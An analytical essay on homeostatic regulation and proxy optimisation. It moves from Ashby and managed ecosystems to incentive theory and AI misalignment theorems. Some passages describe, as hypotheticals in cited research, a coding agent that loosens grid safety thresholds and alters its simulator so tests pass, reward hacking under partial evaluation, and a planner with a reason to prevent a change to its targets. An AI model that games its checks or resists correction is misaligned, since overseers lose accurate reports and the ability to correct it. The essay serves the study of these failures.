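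To keep x at zero, the fast loop has to push as hard as y does, so the growth of y shows in a record of the loop's effort but not in a record of x. The loop can also only push so hard. If its maximum strength is 50, x stays at zero until about t = 85 and passes its limit less than one unit of time later, so someone watching only x would have almost no warning.

### When drift has no limit

An unprotected variable can move without limit only if it grows or wanders instead of settling, has no natural bound, and never brings an essential variable to a trigger as it moves. A weak link to an essential variable imposes a limit, but that limit may be too distant to help. In the example, the limit is 1.1/c, and it holds only if the alarm leads to a setting that stops y.

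Most physical quantities have natural bounds. Ashby remarked that nobody could put a limit on the temperature of a wrongly assembled thermostat without introducing "such new topics as the melting-point of its solder". Dead wood on a forest floor rots as well as accumulates, which limits how much builds up, and a fish population cannot fall below zero. A price level, however, has no ceiling. A bound prevents harm only if the variable reaches it before the harm occurs, and for the fish, zero is the worst possible outcome.

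Close links between an animal's essential variables, where c is near 1, are more useful, and they explain how the animal can manage with a short list. Ashby's account of bleeding shows how many such links there can be. Severe bleeding reduces the volume of circulating blood, and the body constricts vessels in the limbs and muscles and produces extreme thirst. The loss of red corpuscles also reduces the oxygen supply, which stimulates the bone marrow to make more corpuscles. One injury therefore disturbs several regulated quantities at once, and a trigger on any of them can start a response.

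The safeguard depends on timing as well as strength. Ashby's definition requires only that trouble spread "sooner or later", so even an alarm at t = 93 would satisfy it.

An animal's essential variables are the ones its survival depends on, so a variable with almost no link to them, like the length of a man's hair, has almost no effect on whether the animal lives. The same inference fails when people draw up the list for a machine or a government, because they may care about things that barely affect the variables they listed. A rare beetle may have no measurable effect on timber yields, and people may still care very much whether it survives. A weak link is therefore a reason for designers to look more closely at a variable, since changes in it will not show up anywhere else.

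### Evidence from managed ecosystems

Managers of forests, fisheries and farmland often try to hold a few quantities steady in systems that contain many others. Holling and Meffe (1996) argued in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* that this usually ends badly. Their "pathology" is that a system loses resilience, the capacity to withstand outside disturbances, when managers reduce its natural range of variation. The system seems well controlled until a disturbance it could once have absorbed causes a crisis.

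The institutions change too. After some early success, an agency loses sight of its original purpose, cuts research and monitoring, and concentrates on controlling its target more efficiently. Meanwhile, society invests so heavily on the assumption of control that it demands more control. In the example's terms, the agency stops measuring y just as it becomes harder to stop holding x. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should try to retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

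Holling and Meffe supported the argument with several examples, which can show that the pattern occurs but not how often. Cox (2016), in *The pathology of command and control*, found that they and the other main writers on the subject had also stated the theory too informally and inconsistently for anyone to test it reliably. Cox set out its steps as a diagram. In one of them, managers simplify a system to one or a few outputs, and the processes that this view omits begin to deteriorate. The larger system depends on those processes, so it deteriorates too, and the managers respond to the symptoms with more of the same treatment. This sequence requires the neglected process to affect the managed output, after a delay long enough for managers to miss the connection.

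#### Fire suppression

Fire suppression fits the two-variable example closely. Managers watch one variable, the area burned, and hold it down by fighting fires. They leave the other, the amount of dead wood and dense growth, to itself. When crews put out a fire, the fuel it would have burned stays in the forest. Suppression itself adds to the fuel, so the buildup is not pure drift, though nobody intends it.

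*Effects of Fire Suppression on Ecosystems and Diversity* reports on the Blue Mountains of Oregon and Washington, where Douglas-fir and true fir became more abundant between 1941 and 1991 as people suppressed fires. Crowded trees suffer more in droughts, which allows insects and disease to spread, and the trees that die become fuel. Later fires are often larger and more severe than expected under a natural fire regime. Because this evidence compares one region at two dates, it cannot by itself separate the effects of suppression from those of other changes over those fifty years.

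A direct test would need similar forests where nobody fights fires, and there are almost none. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) instead simulated thousands of fires under identical physical conditions and varied only the suppression. Because they set the amount of fuel themselves, they could separate the effect of accumulated fuel from a more immediate effect they call the "suppression bias". Crews easily extinguish mild fires but cannot stop the most intense ones, so the fires that keep burning are disproportionately severe.

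The bias was large. Maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. It raised average severity by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, the same increase as 102 years of simulated fuel accumulation. Some of the severity attributed to decades of accumulated fuel may therefore come from the selection of fires instead.

Suppression reduced the total area burned, so the watched variable improved. But as the researchers increased the fuel, the burned area rose by 3.7 per cent per simulated year under maximum suppression, doubling in 19 years, and by 0.7 per cent without suppression, doubling in 94. When simulated crews concentrated on the more intense fires and let more of the mild ones burn, the share of high-severity burning fell by about 15 per cent compared with no suppression.

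Other simulations suggest that firefighters can greatly reduce the watched variable, burned area. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a study of Mediterranean landscapes, strong active suppression reduced burned area by up to about 89 per cent, with little variation between climate scenarios. An opportunistic strategy reduced it by only 9 to 11 per cent. An agency judged only on burned area would have good reason to choose strong active suppression, however severe the remaining fires were.

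#### Steady yields and hidden thresholds

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) tested a claim close to Holling and Meffe's in three mathematical models. Each model has a threshold beyond which the ecosystem shifts to a worse state. The "safe operating space" is the range of conditions in which that shift is unlikely. The researchers compared runs with and without a manager who reduced fluctuations over periods of a few years.

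The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its water stays clear while less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter each year, and above 1.84 grams it becomes permanently murky with algae. The simulated manager of a point source, such as a sewage plant, made small adjustments to its discharge to offset recent shocks. These adjustments reduced fluctuations with periods shorter than about six years but increased longer ones. As a result, the lake turned murky at lower phosphorus inputs than without the adjustments.

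In the second model, when a manager smoothed the yearly catch from a fish population, the population collapsed at a lower harvesting rate than it did without smoothing. The average catch also rose slightly, which contributed to the collapse. But heavier fishing cannot fully explain the result, because collapse also came earlier when the manager smoothed only the environmental shocks and left the harvesting rule alone.

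The third model was of a dry grassland where shrubs compete with grass. Without smoothing, the grass declined gradually as cattle density increased. When the manager controlled the shrubs to keep the grass steady from year to year, the grass collapsed at a lower cattle density and woody plants took over. When the manager instead reduced the slow fluctuations and accepted larger ones from year to year, grass stayed plentiful across the whole range of cattle densities.

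For linear systems, a theorem called Bode's law explains the trade-off. The logarithm of the variance, summed across all frequencies, stays the same whatever the controller does, so reducing fluctuations at one timescale increases them at another. The three ecosystem models are nonlinear, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory covers them, but the models behaved similarly in simulations. The slow fluctuations were the unprotected variable, and they pushed the ecosystem over its threshold.

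Fluctuations usually grow as an ecosystem approaches a threshold, so a manager who smooths them out can also lose one of the few outward signs of trouble. Strong regulation of x in the two-variable example hides y in much the same way.

Carpenter and colleagues tested a small family of models, which they chose because they contain thresholds, so their results do not show that steady yields endanger every ecosystem. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a later paper that simulates human foragers who divide their effort between habitats, also found a trade-off between reducing variance and preserving the safe operating space.

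*Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* examined what happens when a model leaves out biodiversity's effect on how well an ecosystem functions. In the basic model, which omits this effect, low levels of harvesting were sustainable from any starting point. Adding the effect reduced the combinations of harvesting and productivity that could be sustained, and no level of harvesting was safe from every starting point. A manager who relied on the basic model would set limits that looked safe but were too wide.

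## Why variables outside the set are sacrificed

A variable outside the set can drift because nothing corrects it. It can also be sacrificed, which means the system uses it up to improve a variable in the set. For example, a school that needs higher test scores may take the extra teaching time from music lessons, even though nobody at the school wants less music. Random drift moves a variable up as often as down, whereas sacrifice keeps moving it in whichever direction frees resources.

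In *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an online discussion about AI, Russell (2014) warned that a system optimising only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. The word "often" leaves open when this happens and how extreme the values become. Economists had already worked out part of the answer.

### Paying for some tasks and not others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. They gave the example of paying teachers according to test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to stop promoting curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make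 more pieces of lower quality, or maintain quality but neglect the machines.

In one model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. Suppose the employer pays for results on a measured task and nothing for an unmeasured one. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker more money and is no more tiring, so the worker moves every hour, however small the payment is.

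A fixed wage avoids the problem because workers in the model do not find all work unpleasant and will put in a certain number of hours without extra pay. Within those hours they do not mind which task they do, so they are willing to follow the employer's wishes until a payment for one task gives them a reason to prefer it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assumed that a job done without any of these is worth nothing to the owner, even if it finishes on time. A bonus for punctuality would then get the owner a worthless job, so the best contract of the kind they studied pays a fixed sum. They thought this could explain why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where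 buyers can specify and monitor quality.

They found a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who gain if their store rises in value, typically kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties. Managers of otherwise similar company-owned stores usually received no explicit incentive pay. They argue that strong incentives would have led these managers to neglect the store's long-term value. The evidence fits the model but does not rule out other reasons for paying managers a flat salary.

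The tasks have to compete for the worker's effort. In the teaching example, Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task, with the numerator

Bₘ − Bᵤ(Cₘᵤ/Cᵤᵤ)

Bₘ and Bᵤ are what slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. Cₘᵤ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and Cᵤᵤ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. Suppose the tasks are equally valuable, with Bₘ and Bᵤ both 1. If the tasks compete fully, so that Cₘᵤ equals Cᵤᵤ, the numerator is 0 and the employer should pay nothing for measured results. If Cₘᵤ is half of Cᵤᵤ, the numerator is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, with Cₘᵤ at minus half of Cᵤᵤ, the numerator is 1.5, because paying for test scores also brings more of the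 teaching that nobody tests.

### An optimiser with an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed a similar problem for AI systems. A proxy objective is the objective a system is given when it covers only some of what people value. It plays the part of the list of essential variables, except that the system tries to raise the listed quantities as far as possible instead of keeping them within limits. The model has these parts:

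- A state of the world, s, consists of L attributes that a person values, s₁ to s_L.
- The person's utility, U(s), is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so more of anything uses up resources.
- Each attribute has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot go.
- The proxy objective, Ũ, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It is continuous and rises with each of those J.
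- A robot moves the world through feasible states until Ũ approaches the highest value it can take.

Theorem 1 states that if the robot's path settles at a state s*, every unlisted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose an unlisted attribute k is above its floor at s*. Lower it by a small amount ε. Since C rises with every attribute, C(s* − εeₖ) < C(s*) ≤ 0, where eₖ stands for one unit of attribute k. The cut has freed some resources.
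2. Since C is continuous, the robot can use those resources to raise a listed attribute j by some small amount δ and still have C(s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0.
3. The loss of attribute k leaves Ũ unchanged, and the gain in attribute j raises it. The new state is feasible and has a higher Ũ than s*, so s* was not the best state for the proxy.

This proof does not use the person's utility, so the robot will cut an attribute that people care about intensely as readily as one that hardly matters, and it will trade a large ε for a tiny δ. It needs no hostility or cunning to do this. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that AI models can fail by optimising an incomplete criterion, without deliberate deception, and that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

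Theorem 1 does not prove that the result is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may be no worse than the alternatives, because the gains in the listed attributes may outweigh the losses. The harm depends on where the floors are and how much people lose before an attribute reaches its floor.

### A loss that stops at a floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose none of the attributes can fall below zero.

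The best feasible state has 5 of each attribute, since 4 × 5² = 100, and its utility is 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality. By Theorem 1, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the other two share the whole budget, reaching √50, or 7.07, each. The person's utility is then 14.1, which is 5.9 less than in the best state. Further optimisation doesn't increase this loss.

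The loss can come after real improvement. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which also uses the full budget. Utility is 16. If the robot gradually shifts resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, keeping the two attributes in each pair equal, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout. Someone who checked utility only while it was rising would conclude that the proxy worked well.

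Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use this example to illustrate their theorem about unlimited loss, but it breaks the model's assumptions when attributes can be negative. An attribute's square rises with the attribute only from zero upwards. Lowering well-being from 0 to −3 raises its square from 0 to 9, so the cut uses resources instead of freeing them. A robot that maximises revenue and engagement quality would therefore leave well-being at zero even if its floor were −1,000, and utility would still end at 14.1.

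### A loss with no limit

The loss can grow without limit only if cutting the unlisted attribute still frees resources however low the attribute already is. Theorem 2 gives two conditions that together guarantee unlimited loss for any proxy of the kind in the model.

The first condition is that, for every value of u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u is compact, meaning it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction therefore eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. The second condition is that at least one unlisted attribute has a sufficiently low lower bound. The threshold depends on u, the proxy and the attribute.

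When both conditions hold, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. The theorem also shows that if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy and one path the robot could take.

The proof of the main part reuses the exchange from Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. From that state, if the floor is low enough, the robot can lower the unlisted attribute a little further to raise a listed one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so a robot that maximizes the proxy ends in a state worth less than u.

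A two-attribute example meets the assumptions. Let

U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0

and let the proxy be s₁ alone. The constraint rises with both attributes everywhere, so a unit taken from s₂ always pays for a unit of s₁. A robot that starts with both at zero can set s₁ = t and s₂ = −t, and keep raising t.

| s₁ (listed) | s₂ (unlisted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
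| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −22,026 |

Raising s₁ from zero towards infinity adds at most 1 unit of utility through its own term, which rises from −1 towards 0, while the other term falls without limit. The set of points where utility is at least −20 is bounded, as compactness requires. Both attributes must be above about −3 to reach that utility, and because their sum cannot exceed zero, neither can be above about 3.

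Only a floor on s₂ limits the loss. If s₂ cannot go below −3, the robot stops there and utility stays at about −20.1. With a floor of −10, utility falls to −22,026.

Utility can rise even as an attribute left out of the proxy falls without limit. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes a case in which x + y cannot exceed 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y raises utility by 1, however far x falls. Because x has no lower limit, the feasible set is not compact, and Theorem 2 does not guarantee a loss. If the proxy were x instead, each unit moved from y to x would lower utility by 1, and the loss would be unlimited because y has no lower limit either. The guarantee of a loss for every incomplete proxy therefore depends on compactness, although a particular proxy can still cause unlimited harm without it.

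### What unlimited sacrifice requires

The argument depends on the proxy always rewarding more of the listed attributes. If the robot could reach a point where more of s₁ no longer raised its score, it would then have no reason to take more from s₂. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post about Russell's remark, accepts that maximising some variables probably pushes others to extremes, but notes that this may not happen if the listed variables need only take plausible values.

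The model also assumes that resources taken from one attribute can go to any other, whatever the attributes' current levels. Holmstrom and Milgrom's complementary tasks violate this assumption, because a teacher who neglects one task makes the other harder. Moving resources to the listed attributes must also eventually lose more value than it gains, and continue to do so. This happens when each further unit of a listed attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses.

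Finally, the unlisted attribute must have no fixed lower limit. Most physical quantities have one, but net wealth has no obvious limit, since a household can keep up its spending by borrowing until lenders refuse. Even a fixed limit may be too low to help. In the remodelling example, the builder's attention to the unmeasured part of the job can't fall below zero hours, but the job is already worthless at that point.

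Neth criticises compactness as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors in any actual case are already fixed, and compactness does not show that optimisation will then make things worse. In Neth's example, which satisfies compactness, utility is x + y, both floors are at zero, and states are feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x alone drives y to zero and x to about 4.25. If the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at x = 2 and y = 2, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the incomplete proxy helps.

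The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth rescales the same utility to lie between 0 and 1. The states keep the same order, and maximising x still leads away from the best state, but compactness fails. The same rescaling would turn the fall to −22,026 in the exponential example into a small step towards zero. "Unlimited loss" of utility is therefore meaningful only if the sizes of utility differences are meaningful, not just the order of the states. The fall in s₂ does not depend on how utility is scaled.

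Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some unlisted attribute is above its floor now and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Given Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy ends in a state worse than the present. The condition holds for the start at 3 and 3 but not for the start at 2 and 2. Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it is a more useful test than compactness because people can apply it to one attribute at a time, by asking whether any gain in the listed attributes could make up for losing that attribute entirely. Neth acknowledges that neither condition can be used to predict how soon the decline will come.

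### Catastrophe with bounded utility

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a pessimistic result without assuming unlimited utility, since every outcome in their model has a true value between −1 and 1. They compare an agent that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes with a very capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective. The ignorant agent is useless but does little damage, like an untrained robot that falls over, while the capable one rearranges the world to suit its objective. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below a chosen threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

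Under the paper's assumptions, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's wishes to avoid catastrophe. D measures the gap between the threshold and the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, for the outcome where that average is highest. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective scores 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million, about as much as a small photograph, and at least 2.3 trillion bits if p is one in a trillion.

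The strength of the conclusion therefore depends mainly on p. Marklund and colleagues argue that p is extremely small, because an outcome in their model is a whole history of events and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable. But the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas people's wishes follow patterns. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not reduce the requirement much, though they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

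In their example of a catastrophe, an imagined coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that it keeps passing the tests. This lowers the outage count by sacrificing the grid's safety margin, which the proxy did not include.

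Optimising a proxy can also help in the same model. Marklund and colleagues prove that even when the proxy can contain only a small amount of information, some proxy will outperform the ignorant agent if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Similarly, the content recommender raises utility from 16 to 20 before reducing it to 14.1.

### Partial concern, wrong weights and errors

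Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is completely indifferent to whatever its proxy omits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes this assumption in a version of the multitask model for AI systems. The agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its designers evaluate. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designers' real aims. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into each unevaluated dimension than it would in the ideal allocation, and usually less.

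A simple case shows how much λ matters. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the quality of each grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true weight. The ideal split of effort is 50:50. With λ at 0.5, the unevaluated dimension counts for half as much as the other and gets 20 per cent of the effort. With λ at 0.9, it gets about 1 per cent. Its share never falls to zero, because the first bit of effort on a neglected dimension brings a large return. Without that property, the agent may abandon the dimension entirely.

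Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as an AI agent gains tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds at least one new way for the work to go wrong. If one pair in ten interacts, 10 tools create at least 14.5 dimensions of quality on average and 100 tools create at least 595. Designers who evaluate one dimension per tool would cover at most 69 per cent of these dimensions with 10 tools and 17 per cent with 100. This supports the claim that more of the work goes unevaluated. They further conclude that the distortion's severity grows without bound, but the proposition they cite for this does not compare different degrees of coverage.

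A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if it misjudges how to trade one against another. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with everything people value but weigh the attributes differently than people do. For a bounded set of feasible states, the frontier consists of the states where raising any attribute requires lowering another. They prove that such a proxy can drive utility to some level η or below if and only if a state on the frontier has utility η or less.

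In the content recommender, the frontier includes the state with 10 units of revenue and nothing else, which is worth 10 out of a possible 20. Optimizing a proxy that weights revenue a thousand times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads very close to that state. The other attributes end at about 0.01 each, and the total is 10.03. An equally weighted proxy that omits two of the four attributes does better, with a total of 14.1. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

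A much smaller mistake in the weights can be enough when actions take time. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a large reward, M, at its final goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can return. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage that is useful only for reaching the goal. If M is 100 and each visit to the goal takes 1,000 steps, the goal yields 0.1 per step and the intermediate stage yields 5. An agent that maximises the average proxy reward stays at the intermediate stage and never goes on to the goal.

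Other proxies cause no such loss. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write a proxy as the true goal plus an error, and examine the goal among cases whose proxy scores exceed a rising threshold. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the proxy. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance of the error, the expected goal rises by about two-thirds of a unit for each unit the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the correlation between proxy and goal among cases above the threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

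The result changes when the error can occasionally be enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which extreme proxy scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Choosing ever higher scores therefore drives the expected goal to its minimum. They had to build that link between error and goal into the example. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the link results from the shared constraint, because once the budget is fully in use, any further gain on the list requires reducing something else.

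## Whether aiming for a range removes the pressure

The theorem on sacrificed attributes concerns a robot whose score rises with every extra unit of a listed attribute. Ashby's slow loop has no such score, so moving a homeostat's magnets from 5 degrees off centre to 2 brings no benefit. A system that aims for ranges may therefore be under no pressure to sacrifice the variables left off its list.

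### Where the proof breaks down

The robot in the proof always gains by trading an unlisted attribute for a listed one, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy is "strictly increasing" in each listed attribute. A range breaks that assumption, because more of a listed attribute adds nothing to the proxy within the range and lowers the proxy above the upper limit. In either case, the robot has no reason to make the trade.

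In the content recommender, maximising revenue and engagement quality left a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20. Suppose a system starts from the same state, with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, but only has to keep the first two between 4 and 6. It can stop when both reach 4. Within the same budget, diversity and well-being are still at 5.8 each, and the total is 19.7.

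Animals enforce upper limits as well as lower ones. When blood sugar rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Above about 0.18 per cent, as Ashby noted, the kidneys excrete glucose in the urine, so the body throws away fuel it may need the next day.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, thinks AI systems should have goals of this kind. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) call them homeostatic goals, after the biological term for keeping internal conditions steady. (Three Laws is a forum username.) They argue that too much of a biological good harms the objective the agent was pursuing, apart from any side effects, so an agent should actively avoid excess. This is a stricter demand than optimising less hard.

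They also want an agent to have several such goals, none of which can stand in for another. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. Their suggested reward is

−Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the importance of goal i. With equal weights of 1, a single variable that is 10 units off target costs 100 points, while ten variables that are each 1 unit off cost 10 points between them. The agent does best by attending to whichever variable is furthest from its target. When all of them are close, it can rest. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips makes about 100 and stops.

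According to Pihlakas and Three Laws, such an agent is likely to accept correction more readily than a maximiser, because its design assumes that people may change the targets. Whether it does depends on how the designers write the goal. A homeostat cannot resist a change of target, because it predicts nothing. But a planner whose goal is to keep a quantity between 0 and 5 can predict that the quantity will leave that range if someone moves the target to between 15 and 20, which gives it a reason to prevent the change. It would not have this reason if its goal were instead to meet whatever target is current.

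### Ranges that leave little for anything else

Even if aiming for a range removes a system's incentive to take from the unlisted attributes, it may not create an incentive to preserve them. In the recommender, a state with 4 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of anything else is feasible and meets both targets. Its total is 8, below the maximiser's 14.1, and it leaves most of the budget unused. Ashby's random search would keep that state as readily as the one with a total of 19.7.

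Much also depends on where the limits are. If revenue and engagement quality sit exactly at their lower limit, and the rest of the budget goes equally to diversity and well-being, the results are:

| Lower limit for revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being, each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

At the bottom of the table, aiming for a range does the same damage as aiming for a maximum. No state meets both targets when they are above 7.07. An ultrastable system with a lower limit of 8 would keep changing settings for as long as it ran. A planner using the squared formula with targets of 8 would push revenue and engagement quality as close to 8 as it could, leaving nothing for the other two. Pihlakas and Three Laws concede the problem and describe such a goal as "demanding all attention because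 it forever stays furthest from being satisfied". They propose triage, in which the agent abandons targets it cannot meet without losing too much elsewhere. The agent can take a loss into account only if its goals include the thing lost.

Another weakness of their squared formula is that it sets a point instead of a range. A variable 0.1 units from its target still lowers the agent's score by 0.01 points. If correcting it would take effort away from another listed goal, the agent will leave it alone. If correcting it would only use up something unlisted, the agent will do so for even 0.01 points. Diminishing returns therefore protect only the listed goals from one another. Ashby's critical states avoid this problem because they create a band in which every value scores the same.

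Few practical systems have only ranges to meet. Pihlakas and Three Laws accept that some goals, such as accumulating money, have no natural upper limit, and they suggest giving these goals diminishing returns too. But the usual choice is a logarithm, which keeps rising by the same amount each time the total doubles. It is still strictly increasing, so the theorem applies to it.

In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose treating some requirements as constraints instead of scores, so that, for example, no gain in helpfulness would make a breach of privacy acceptable. Such a constraint can protect privacy if the designers include it. If the system still maximises the rest of the objective, the pressure falls on any variable that is neither in the objective nor protected by a constraint.

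### Paying for disturbances out of reserves

Suppose a system aims only for ranges, the ranges are wide, and every essential variable starts inside its range. Disturbances will still move the variables, and something has to absorb each disturbance.

An animal's body often holds an essential variable steady by drawing on other parts of itself. After severe bleeding, for example, vessels in the limbs constrict, which drives blood to what Ashby called "the more essential internal organs", and fluid passes from the tissues into the bloodstream. When blood sugar falls, the liver converts its store of glycogen into glucose.

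An animal can usually draw on its reserves safely because it refills them. Low blood sugar also stimulates the appetite, and a loss of water makes the animal thirsty. The signal that makes the body use a reserve therefore also prompts the animal to replace it. A designed system won't necessarily have a similar arrangement.

A water company, for example, might have to keep a reservoir between two levels. In dry years it tops up the reservoir by pumping from an aquifer, which isn't on its list of essential variables. Each dry year takes 3 units from the aquifer and each wet year returns 1. If the aquifer starts with 60 units and dry and wet years alternate, starting with a dry one, the company's record shows perfect regulation for 58 years, by which time the aquifer has 2 units left. The next dry year needs 3, so the reservoir falls below its lower limit.

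The range stays the same, but the total sacrifice needed to stay inside it grows with every dry year. Pihlakas and Three Laws make a related point about goals that are bounded at any one time but not across time. A person's appetite for novelty, for example, may be satisfied today and return tomorrow. If a reserve has no floor, as with debt while lenders remain willing, the total sacrifice has no limit.

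An ultrastable system tends to keep settings that draw down reserves, even though it does not seek reserves out. A setting lasts until a disturbance makes it fail, and access to a large reserve makes failure less likely. Suppose half of the available settings use the aquifer and have a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, while the other half do not use it and have a 20 per cent chance. Settings that use the aquifer then last 50 years on average, and the others last 5. If the system draws new settings at random and finds them quickly, it will use the aquifer about 91 per cent of the time (50 years out of every 55) for as long as the water lasts.

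This tendency is weaker than the pressure on a maximiser. It favours settings that withstand the disturbances that actually occur, but gives no further advantage to settings that could withstand disturbances a hundred times larger. It also disappears if the settings that spare the reserve are equally robust. But aiming for a range does not by itself remove the tendency, because it can arise without planning and without a score that rises forever.

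### Maximising the chance of staying in range

The homeostat responds only after a magnet has swung too far. A more capable system could predict disturbances and prepare for them. It might then treat its goal as maximizing the probability of staying in range, and any probability below 1 leaves room for improvement.

Suppose the probability of staying in range for a year is

P = 1 − e^(−0.1r)

where r is the amount that the planner takes from unprotected variables that year to build up its defences. Solving for r gives r = −10 ln(1 − P). A 99 per cent chance therefore costs 46 units and a 99.99 per cent chance costs 92. Each tenfold cut in the risk costs another 23 units.

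Going from 92 units to 1,000 reduces the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the probability keeps rising with r, and nothing in the planner's goal counts against taking more. The strength of its defences is in effect a new listed attribute, and the planner's score strictly increases with it. The theorem therefore applies again, and every unlisted attribute that can be traded for stronger defences falls to its minimum.

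Stating an acceptable risk would stop this. If the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure in a year, the planner can stop at 46 units. They also have to state the period. If the years are independent, a 99 per cent chance of staying in range for a century requires a chance of about 99.99 per cent each year, which takes 92 units a year instead of 46. No constant number of units a year is enough to stay in range for ever, because even a small annual risk eventually produces a failure if it never shrinks.

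Pihlakas and Three Laws recognise this pressure. They list guarantees against future risks among the goals that remain unbounded, and they warn that an AI with an overly strong safety constraint might devote the universe's resources to checking that it is safe. They propose giving safety checks diminishing returns as well. But in this example the returns already diminish steeply, and the planner still takes everything because it has no other use for the resources.

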